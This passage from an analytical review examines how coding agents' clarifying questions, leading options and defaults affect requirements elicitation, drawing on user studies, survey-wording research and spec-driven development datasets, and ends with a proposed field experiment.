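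Fifteen programmers used three versions of an assistant, one for each of three small tasks. Each time they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions:

| Measure | No tests to check | Accept or reject a test | Supply the expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

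Accepting or rejecting tests clearly improved correctness, and both kinds of test reduced the workload. The other differences in correctness and time could be due to chance. Some of the improvement was automatic, because a correct answer removed one or two wrong programs from the list. The participants already knew what each function was supposed to do, so the tests didn't help them discover requirements.

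One test used a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw this answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply it wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct program. When Fakhoury and colleagues took the answers from reference solutions instead of people, accuracy on two benchmarks rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions, though real users would probably gain less.

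They also point out that people might not have noticed if the test had suggested 3. A later study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Brun and colleagues, 2026), supports this concern. In it, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain English explanations did not help overall.

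Eleven of Aporia's 14 users said they didn't always engage with the tests that the tools wrote, which is a problem for any requirements interview that ends by asking the user to approve tests. Some used Aporia's tests in a less demanding way and read their names to decide what to try in the app. The product manager could do the same. Even someone who can't read the code can take a test called "deleted contacts stay out of the export" as a reminder to delete a contact and look at the file.

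Participants in other human studies don't answer the questions. For *Curiosity by Design*, computing students rated clarification questions for 100 vague coding prompts, but they hadn't written the prompts and didn't have to answer the questions. A question that looked sensible to them could still be useless to the person who wrote the prompt.

### After answering, people may check less

Aporia's users seem to have thought harder because of the questions. An experiment outside programming found nearly the opposite. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made its recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement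 stated in the task, for example by proposing a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the recommendations followed the preferences that people had just given. The evidence that questions made people worse at finding errors is weaker than the table might suggest. People who had answered questions pointed out the error in 30% of faulty recommendations, compared with 38% for people who had not, and this difference could be due to chance.

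The location of the error made a clearer difference. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation unchanged when the error was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was in another part.

Suppose the product manager requests that only the account owner receive the exported file. The agent asks whether the download link should arrive by e-mail or appear in the app, and the product manager chooses e-mail. The draft spec then calls for the link to be e-mailed to everyone who works at the shop. This matches the answer but breaks the original rule, and the product manager may be less likely to notice because they have just discussed the link.

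The two experiments' results are compatible because they measured different things. Kasibatla and colleagues tested how well people could describe their software, while Zheng and colleagues tested whether participants would object to a planted mistake. Aporia's users also answered far more questions and had a list to check the result against. Repeating the Aporia study with an error planted in the finished code would show whether such a list is enough to keep people checking.

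## How questions lead and tire the people who answer them

Suppose the agent asks the invoicing firm's product manager how often the automatic export should run. The product manager honestly answers "monthly". The spec now includes a scheduler because the agent brought up automatic exports, which nobody at the firm had asked for.

Questions can lead people in several ways. These invented examples for the export each have a version that leaves the answer more open:

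| How the question leads | Leading version | More neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list leaves out other answers | Should the file be CSV, JSON or XML? | What will the shops do with the file? |
| A recommended option works as a default | How long should the link work: 30 days (recommended), a week or a day? | How soon after requesting an export does a shop download it? |
| The wording takes a feature for granted | How often should the automatic export run? | When do shops need an export? |
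| "Also" enlarges the scope | Should the export also include payment reminders? | Which records does a shop need in the file? |

The neutral questions are more likely to bring out reasons. If the agent asks what the shops will do with the file, it may learn that their accountants want one file per quarter, with the columns in a fixed order, whereas offering a list of formats would only tell it which format they want.

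Survey researchers have measured some of these effects. Most of their respondents were giving opinions on politics or everyday matters, so the percentages won't apply to a developer who knows the product, but some of the causes probably will.

### Few people go outside the list

After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Some voters heard five possible answers, and others had to come up with their own. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives the results:

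| | Heard five answers | Heard none |
|---|---|---|
| Named the economy | 58% | 35% |
| Gave an answer outside the five | 8% | 43% |

The voters who heard the list could give a different answer, just as users can type their own in Claude Code's menu. Few voters did, so an "Other" field is probably a weak safeguard against a bad list.

Schuman and Presser's *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* provides data from over 200 experiments in 34 surveys. They also found one of the largest gaps between open and closed questions when they asked people what was most important for children to prepare them for life. According to *Other problems with polls*, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only 4.6% mentioned it without one. We can't tell which figure is closer to what people believed. Some may have agreed with the idea but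 not thought of it, while others may have picked it because it sounded good.

A list of options is unlikely to change a product manager's answer about a fact they already know. Someone whose largest account holds 400,000 invoices won't choose "under 1,000", though the agent will learn less if the highest option is "over 10,000". Lists should influence answers more when the product manager has never considered the choice. If the options are invoices, contacts and staff notes, few people would think to type "but not the deleted contacts".

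The wording of an option can also affect people's answers. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy. 52% chose domestic policy and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, the second option was "the war on terrorism", and the figures were 33% and 52%. The product manager might similarly accept "all contacts" but reject "all contacts, including deleted ones", even if both options produce the same file.

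People who read a list tend to choose items near the top, so Pew randomises the order of many of its lists. An agent that always puts its recommended option first gives that option two advantages: the recommendation and the position.

### Recommendations matter most when they are wrong

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. A recommended option still requires a reply, but in Spec Kit typing "yes" is enough.

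Defaults have a considerable effect on average. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, researchers summarise their meta-analysis, which pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. In a choice between two options, people chose the preselected one 27% more often on average.

The effect also depends on what people would have chosen without a default. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites a study in which 79% of people chose to donate when there was no default. Making donation the default raised this only to 82%, but making "don't donate" the default lowered it to 42%. If recommended options work in a similar way, they change answers mostly when the agent has misjudged what people want.

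*The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults that favoured taking action had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A developer answering an agent usually has no time limit and often has a firm opinion. But a product manager who has a meeting in five minutes and no view on how long a download link should last is more like the people who had to decide quickly.

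None of the studies of coding tools described so far measured how often users accept the recommended option. A high rate wouldn't prove that recommendations mislead people, because the recommended option may be right, or may reflect common practice that the user doesn't know about. A toolmaker could test this by randomly choosing which option to mark as recommended when there is no strong reason to favor either.

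Some people choose a convenient answer because a better one would take too much thought. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, calls this satisficing. People who satisfice may consider only part of what they know, or answer without consulting their memory.

Developers have more reason than survey respondents to think about their answers, since they have to live with the software. They can answer many questions about their product easily, but some take work even for an expert. To decide how long the link should last, the product manager might need to ask the support team how quickly shops collect their files. Many people wouldn't bother to ask with "30 days (recommended)" already on the screen.

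Pew also warns that people tend to agree with statements, especially if they know little about the subject, and suggests offering a choice between two statements instead. An agent could ask "Should exports be open to all staff or only to the owner?" rather than "Only the owner should be able to export, right?" This probably matters more for a question about background jobs than for one about staff, which the product manager understands.

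### Human interviewers make mistakes too

Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, in *Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, had 110 master's students, in 28 groups, interview an instructor who played the customer. They identified 34 kinds of mistake in the groups' first interviews, including these:

| Mistake | Groups that made it |
|---|---|
| Asked vague questions | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Ended without summarising what they had learned | 19 of 28 (68%) |
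| Didn't build rapport with the customer | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Didn't identify other relevant people | 12 of 28 (43%) |

Nine groups from a second set of students did three interviews each and showed no overall improvement with practice.

An interviewer can enlarge a project's scope by mistake. In one case, a student's explanation of system security frightened the customer, who then raised security concerns that the project didn't call for. An agent could do the same by asking whether the export needs encryption, an audit log and a second login step, because the product manager may not want to be the one who refuses a security measure.

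A neutral question still has to be about something specific, and trying too hard to be neutral can make it too vague. "What are your expectations?" doesn't push anyone towards an answer, but the customer couldn't give a useful one. Another group asked "what do you think is the better performance" and wrote down a reply about customers tracking their requests online, which had nothing to do with performance.

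*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) used GPT-4o as the interviewer. In 33 interviews, students played a client who needed software for a hair salon or a ski resort. (Jin and colleagues appear to have replayed these interviews to check their simulated user.) GPT-4o had a three-sentence prompt in 16 interviews and detailed guidelines on how to interview in the other 17.

Participants rated the interviews for common mistakes. In 64.2% of ratings for the detailed prompt and 59.1% for the short one, they disagreed that a given mistake had occurred. Korn and colleagues judge these results comparable to the ratings of 18 interviews that people conducted in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the two sets had different raters and the human interviewers were trained students.

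With the short prompt, GPT-4o elicited 60.9% of the requirements fully and another 12.8% partly. The participants were real people, but like simulated users, they had been given the answers, because they had just read the business description that the researchers used to draw up the list of requirements. Korn and colleagues report no comparable figure for human interviewers.

The short prompt also led to more questions that introduced new ideas, 15.3% compared with 10.4%. One question from GPT-4o was whether the client wanted additional features "such as appointment reminders, loyalty programs, or feedback collection". Korn and colleagues observed that the model's suggestions occasionally influenced the direction of the conversation. They don't report how many of the suggested features the participants accepted, so we can't judge how much the questions enlarged the scope.

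*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) examined single questions instead of whole interviews. Four interviewers with at least two years of industry experience asked people how they find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The researchers picked 20 of their follow-up questions and had GPT-4o write its own for the same points in the conversations. Online raters scored one set or the other for relevance, clarity and informativeness. GPT-4o's questions averaged 0.2 points higher on each six-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

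Next, an analyst with three years' experience checked 30 of the interviewers' questions for 14 kinds of mistake, and found one in 177 of the 420 checks (42%). All 30 questions failed to explore alternatives, and 27 could be understood in more than one way. The analyst and GPT-4o then each wrote questions to avoid a particular mistake. Raters thought GPT-4o's question avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs (68%).

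GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models can presumably write questions at least as well when told which mistake to avoid. A team could add a line to its agent's instructions, such as "don't ask about the details of a feature until the user has said they want it". But Shen and colleagues' raters only read the questions and nobody answered them, so we don't know whether the better-rated questions would have brought out more requirements.

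### What makes an interview tiring

The effort of answering depends on how hard the questions are as well as how many there are. Ten questions about facts that the product manager knows may take less effort than two about rules that nobody has decided yet. Pew advises against asking several difficult questions in a row.

Open questions also take more effort to answer. According to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, people skip them more often than closed ones, partly because choosing from a list is quicker and easier. Aporia's designers switched to yes/no questions after their pilot users found written answers too much effort. If an agent asked only neutral, open questions like those in the table at the start of this section, people would probably stop answering sooner.

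During testing, Korn and colleagues' interviewer often asked several questions at once, which overwhelmed people, so the researchers told it to ask one at a time, or two if they were closely related. Asking questions in batches also rules out some follow-ups. Of the 146 follow-up questions that Shen and colleagues analysed, 75 made sense only in light of something said earlier.

Asking questions one at a time means more waiting, though. A reasonable compromise would be to batch simple, unrelated questions, such as who may export and how many invoices the largest account holds. The agent could ask separately about the file's contents, where one answer is likely to raise another question.

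**Relevance and repetition.** In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 66 software professionals and students in Brazil about their work, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. When participants selected the interview's weaknesses, 28.8% chose generic questions and the same share chose limited sensitivity to their answers. Participants also complained about repetitive questions.

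Most participants were still satisfied, and 89.4% would take part again. But Gheyi and colleagues counted only people who finished the interview and sent in the results, so that figure excludes anyone who got bored and left.

The studies of coding tools described so far don't report how many users abandon an interview either. Aporia's users reported little extra effort, but their sessions lasted only 25 minutes. When participants in Korn and colleagues' study said they were short of time or interest, the interviewer ended the conversation quickly and could leave out the closing summary. Ending quickly is considerate, but without the summary participants lose a chance to correct a mistake.

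People are likely to answer less carefully as an interview goes on, so an agent should ask its most important questions early. It can skip the easy, interesting questions that Pew often recommends for opening a survey, because a product manager who has just requested an export already has a stake in the subject, unlike a stranger taking a survey. A recommended option may also have the most influence on late questions, if tired people decide as quickly as those in the experiments on decision time.

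### When a question is worth the user's time

A simple rule weighs the burden of a question against its benefit. The agent should ask when the chance that its assumption is wrong, multiplied by the cost of rework, is greater than the cost of answering:

*p* × *R* > *A*

Here *p* is the chance that the assumption is wrong, *R* is the cost of putting it right later, and *A* is the cost of answering now. The two costs need the same unit, such as minutes of people's time. With invented numbers, two questions about the export might compare like this:

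| | What should the file be called? | Should the file include deleted contacts? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong assumption (*p*) | 40% | 10% |
| Cost of rework (*R*) | 2 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Expected rework (*p* × *R*) | 0.8 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Cost of answering (*A*) | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Should the agent ask? | No | Yes |

The agent is four times as likely to be wrong about the name, but a developer can change a name in two minutes. If deleted contacts reach customers, the firm has to correct the code, find out who downloaded the files and write to them. The question about deleted contacts is therefore worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2/600, or about 0.3%, so even an agent that is 99% sure should ask.

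Spec Kit's agent ranks questions by a similar product of impact and uncertainty. Its example scores impact from 1 to 5, so the most expensive mistake can count only five times as much as the cheapest. In this table, the most expensive mistake costs 300 times as much as the cheapest.

The rule assumes that the user's answer will correct a wrong assumption, which a leading question makes less likely. Suppose the agent marks "include all contacts" as recommended, and half of all users would accept this even when it is wrong. The question then prevents an average of only 30 minutes of rework instead of 60:

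0.10 × 0.50 × 600 = 30 minutes

It is still worth asking, but when the user accepts the wrong option, the spec records the agent's mistake as the user's decision.

Agents may estimate all three numbers badly. The same model that made the assumption also estimates the chance of a mistake. An agent also sees only part of the rework a mistake would require. Excluding deleted contacts looks like a one-line change in the code, but the repository may not mention the letters to customers or the complaint to a regulator that a mistake could lead to.

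The time needed to answer a question depends on the person. A product manager might know the answer at once or need two days to get it from a lawyer. Besides taking time, each question may make the person answer later ones less carefully.

A team can at least tell the agent which choices, such as those about personal data or payments, would require a lot of rework if the agent got them wrong.

### Why some leading is useful

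Options can remind people of needs they would recognise but not recall. The neutral question "Which records does a shop need in the file?" probably won't bring out the rule about deleted contacts unless the agent mentions that the database still holds them. Similarly, when Korn and colleagues' interviewer asked one participant to describe how a customer would make a booking, the participant wasn't sure and asked for help. The interviewer then offered a step-by-step example; another open question would not have helped.

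However, people sometimes choose an option without having a considered view. *Response options and the measurement of political knowledge* describes an experiment on why people seem to know more when they answer closed questions. The number and difficulty of the options greatly affected how much they appeared to know. If an agent offers "24 hours", "ten years" and "never expires", the product manager will probably choose the first, but the agent will have learned very little about how long the shops need.

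Some extra effort can also be worthwhile. A recommended option saves time on minor choices, but for major ones the agent could leave out the recommendation and make the user choose. Many of Aporia's users thought of new points this way. The experiments on decision time also give some reason to slow people down, though they may not use the extra time to think.

An agent can combine open and closed questions if it asks the open one first. Pew's researchers sometimes pilot open questions and turn the most common answers into a list of choices. They also find that people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention the same ideas in a later open answer. If an agent shows its list first and then asks whether there is anything else, the person may therefore just repeat ideas from the list.

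Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which covers Schuman and Presser's book on these experiments, also recommends starting with open questions. It advises offering "don't know" as an answer when the goal is to collect informed opinions. In a requirements interview, this would let the agent mark a point as unresolved instead of recording a guess as a decision.

For the deleted contacts, the agent might write: "The database keeps deleted contacts for ninety days. Should an export include them, leave them out, or do you need to check with someone first?"

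## Use in repositories and teams

If the product manager answers the question about deleted contacts, the answer may go into a spec that the firm keeps with its code, or it may remain only in the chat. Researchers who study real projects mostly see the files, so they know a good deal about how developers write specs but much less about the questions asked beforehand.

### 470,795 specs and no count of the questions

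*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* has the largest collection of such files. Its July 2026 search of GitHub found 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public repositories, and 92% of the files were first committed that year. The paper counts Kiro's 32,972 requirements documents separately because Kiro uses different file names.

The dataset records 39 features of the text for nearly every spec file. These include the number of `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]` markers, which Spec Kit's agent leaves where it can't settle a point, and whether the file has a section for open questions. The researchers report no totals for either. None of the features covers the "Clarifications" section where Spec Kit's agent records questions and answers, but anyone could count those sections because the text of the files is public.

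The counts would be hard to interpret. A leftover marker means the file has an open question, but a file without markers could come from a thorough interview or from an agent that guessed everything. A "Clarifications" section suggests that someone ran the clarify command, though an agent may have answered its own questions, as with *clarify executor*.

Later revisions don't show much about whether an interview took place either. The researchers selected 266 repositories with at least ten stars, an open-source licence and ten or more commits to their specs. In these, 81.5% of spec files had a single recorded commit (74% each for Spec Kit and Kiro). The true number of revisions is higher, because the histories miss changes made before a file moved, and developers often merge several edits into one commit. An interview also usually takes place before the first commit. If the product manager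 drafts the export spec, answers five questions and then saves the file to the repository, the history contains one commit, just as it would without any questions.

### What people do with the tools

The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools of this kind, and compared practice with the tools' instructions:

| Instruction | Practice |
|---|---|
| Keep implementation detail out of the spec (Spec Kit and OpenSpec, another toolkit) | 77.6% of specs contained some. In Spec Kit's, it filled a section or more in 88%. |
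| Check each document before the next step (Spec Kit and Kiro) | Seven interviewees read specs in full, seven read them partly, and five mainly left it to agents. |
| Follow the tool's standard steps | Two interviewees used a tool with its default settings. |

A language model assessed the content of the specs in a sample of 1,000 documents. OpenSpec accounts for 78% of the files in the 266 repositories, so the overall percentages mostly describe that toolkit. The comparison of instructions covers approval, maintenance and testing but not clarifying questions, and it can't be used to estimate how many Spec Kit users skip the clarify step.

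Twelve of the 21 people interviewed developed specs through conversation or research with an agent, some using interview-style prompts. Six started from documents that others in their organisation had written, such as product requirements, so colleagues may already have asked the important questions.

Four interviewees said that working on a spec had clarified their thinking, and five said that they had found gaps in what they wanted by reading the agent's draft. One asks "is that what I want?" while reading it. These accounts are evidence that correcting a draft helps, at least as much as that answering questions does. Nobody described a tool that presents design alternatives, although four interviewees used Spec Kit, whose clarify command offers lettered options. Those four may not have run the command, or may not have thought of its options as design alternatives.

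A team on Reddit compared spec-driven work with direct prompting. The spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This is one team's report, and it concerns specs in general rather than interviews led by agents.

### Conversations missing from the files

A line in a spec doesn't show how someone reached a decision, and public files leave out abandoned interviews. Three of the 21 interviewees discard their specs after implementation, and the collection doesn't include private companies' specs.

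Spec files seldom show who besides the author took part. In the 266 repositories, 98.3% of spec files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. For example, if the product manager phones a lawyer about deleted contacts and the developer types in the answer, only the developer's name appears.

Some developers publish their conversations with agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 14,789 sessions that developers had exported to their repositories as text files with 5,785 from *SWE-chat*, a collection that had grown to more than 229,000 user prompts by September 2026. Researchers could look for repositories that contain both a spec and the chat behind it, then trace each line of the spec to an answer, a recommendation or a guess. The results would describe only developers willing to make their chats public, and would miss anything settled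 outside the chat, such as in a phone call to a lawyer.

### Three teams before and after Spec Kit

Studies of teams can measure what happens after the spec is written. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) followed 14 engineers in three teams at one medium-sized organisation. One team worked on a dashboard for business customers, one on a consumer web app and one on internal tools. Eight engineers had three to five years' experience, and the other six had more.

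For two months the teams worked as usual, with informal tickets and AI tools that each engineer used when it suited them. For the next two months they used Spec Kit for all changes of medium or high impact. These were the approximate results:

| Measure | Before | With Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to deliver a feature | 8–12 working days | 6–9 working days |
| Late urgent fixes per sprint | 3–5 | 1–2 |
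| Releases withdrawn per month | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Changed lines reverted within two weeks | 12–18% | 6–10% |
| Engineers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Time to write a spec and plan for a medium feature | No formal specs | 45–90 minutes |

Every measure improved, and spending an hour or so on writing is worthwhile if it saves two days. But the numbers are small. Over two months, the teams went from between four and eight withdrawn releases to at most two, and a couple of bad weeks in the first period could explain much of that drop. Senior engineers said the change moved effort from late review to early specification, even where the total effort stayed about the same.

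We can't tell whether the teams held any requirements interviews. They wrote a constitution for each project and then used the `specify`, `plan` and `tasks` commands. Farrag doesn't mention `clarify` in this procedure or in the overview of Spec Kit's commands. Some engineers may have run it anyway, or answered questions that `specify` had left as markers, but the study has no count of either.

Even with a count, a before-and-after comparison couldn't show that the questions prevented urgent fixes, because the teams adopted several practices at once. Their constitutions set testing requirements, and they wrote down what each app's server would provide to its user interface, which Farrag says reduced mismatches between the two. These practices could have prevented urgent fixes without the questions. Farrag also acknowledges that the AI models may have improved during the four months.

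A team that kept its old methods throughout would have helped. Suppose urgent fixes fell from 4 to 1.5 per sprint in a team that adopted Spec Kit, and from 4 to 3 in one that didn't. The estimated effect of Spec Kit is the difference between the two falls:

(4 − 1.5) − (4 − 3) = 1.5 fewer fixes per sprint

This would still be the effect of the whole toolkit. To isolate the effect of the questions, a study would have to compare teams that use Spec Kit with the clarify command to teams that use it without.

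### Good specs and good code

Claudino and colleagues compared projects with each other instead of following them over time. Their framework, EPIC, contains 40 practices for writing specs, plans and tasks, such as giving each requirement its own number, stating measurable results and listing what is out of scope. The practices fall under ten qualities, including clarity, completeness and consistency. Two researchers first scored the same 36 projects to check that they agreed, then divided the other 78 between them. Each project received 0 to 3 points for every quality, for a maximum of 30. These are the medians for projects with low (18 or less), middle and high (23 or more) scores:

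| Measure | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162 | 162 | 137 |
| Bug fixes as a share of commits | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |

The projects with the best specs had less complex code and fewer vulnerabilities. However, the middle group did no better than the lowest on vulnerabilities, and the difference in probable bugs between the highest and lowest groups could be due to chance. The relationships are also weak. The strongest correlation with the total score in this table is −0.21, so a project's rank for spec quality accounts for about 4% of the variation in its rank for bug fixes.

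Well-run projects may simply produce both better specs and better code. Claudino and colleagues didn't adjust for differences such as size, programming language or number of contributors.

The first three measures come from a program that scans code for suspicious patterns and counts its branches. If the invoicing firm's export mistakenly included deleted contacts, the program would not detect it. The mistake would affect the results only if somebody noticed it and labelled the repair as a fix.

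None of the scores depends on whether an agent interviewed anyone. The practices closest to questioning are marking unresolved decisions and tracking them, and a careful developer can do both alone. The researchers have also turned EPIC into instructions for a coding agent. In their example, the agent found that a project's instructions relied on a file but left out the step that creates it. The agent took the missing step from the repository and wrote questions for the user about the choices the file left open. This division of work is sensible, but the researchers haven't tested whether it leads to better software.

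### Which practices seem worth the trouble

Claudino and colleagues also asked 15 practitioners to rate the practices and explain their reasons. A majority agreed with each of the 40. Fourteen agreed with describing exceptional cases, stating technical and quality constraints, and using "must" and similar words consistently. One practitioner recalled having to redo large subsystems because nobody had stated the constraints. Eleven agreed with tracking unresolved points.

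Participants gave weaker support to practices that produce more text than people will read. Four disagreed with linking every requirement to its implementation, and one of them doubted that anyone would read everything agents generate. Six were neutral about detailed delivery planning, which one participant considered unnecessary early in a project, when people just want something that runs.

Three disagreed with specifying in advance what should happen when a dependency such as an outside service fails. One of them expected the agent to ask when the problem came up. In the tests and logs described earlier, agents often didn't notice that information was missing, or noticed and carried on. The invoicing firm would be safer deciding now what a customer gets when an export breaks off.

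These are opinions about costs and benefits. Nobody timed the practices, and the participants didn't try EPIC in their own projects.

### The missing field experiment

None of these studies had the same people do comparable tasks with and without a requirements interview and then measured rework, defects and total time. Asking people whether the interview saved time isn't enough, because they can misjudge it. Farrag cites a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation, in which 16 experienced developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but were 19% slower.

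A person can't do the same task twice, because the questions from the first attempt would influence the second. In a laboratory, some people could do each task with an interview and others without, and everyone would do some tasks each way. At a company, each request arises only once, so the requests that get an interview would have to be chosen at random. People should write their requests before this choice is made, because they might write more if they know the agent won't ask anything.

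*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* suggests comparing tasks where the agent receives a spec, tasks where the developer writes one but the agent doesn't receive it, and tasks without a spec. An experiment on questions could adapt this and add a draft without questions:

| Condition | What the person does first | What the coding agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | Writes the request | The request |
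| Draft | Corrects a drafted spec | The corrected spec |
| Interview | Answers questions and corrects the spec | The corrected spec |
| Interview, spec withheld | Answers questions and corrects the spec | The request |

The difference in results between "Interview" and "Draft" is what the questions add. If people get better software in the withheld condition than with the request only, part of the benefit comes from having thought about the feature. For example, a product manager who has already decided to exclude staff notes may notice sooner that the first version includes them. The withheld condition is best run on a test copy of the software, because the agent will make mistakes that the person has already told it how to avoid.

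A study of these interviews should count the time people spend answering questions, waiting for colleagues, reading the spec and repairing the software after release. When it measures rework, it should separate needs that the agent missed from wishes that people formed later. Reviewers should check the software for defects without knowing which condition produced it. The study should run for months, because a defect such as a deleted contact may go unnoticed until a shop's client complains. Abandoned interviews must stay in the results, because dropping them would limit the findings to people patient enough to finish.

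Sample size is probably the biggest obstacle to measuring the effect of interviews. Suppose they cut the share of features with a serious missed requirement from 10% to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 features with interviews and 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. If Farrag's 14 engineers each finished a feature every two weeks, they would need more than two years to produce that many.

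Amazon or Anthropic could get that number much faster by randomizing whether their tools suggest an interview. They could measure how long people spend answering and how much code they later change. They would have to ask the firm to learn about the complaint from the shop's client.
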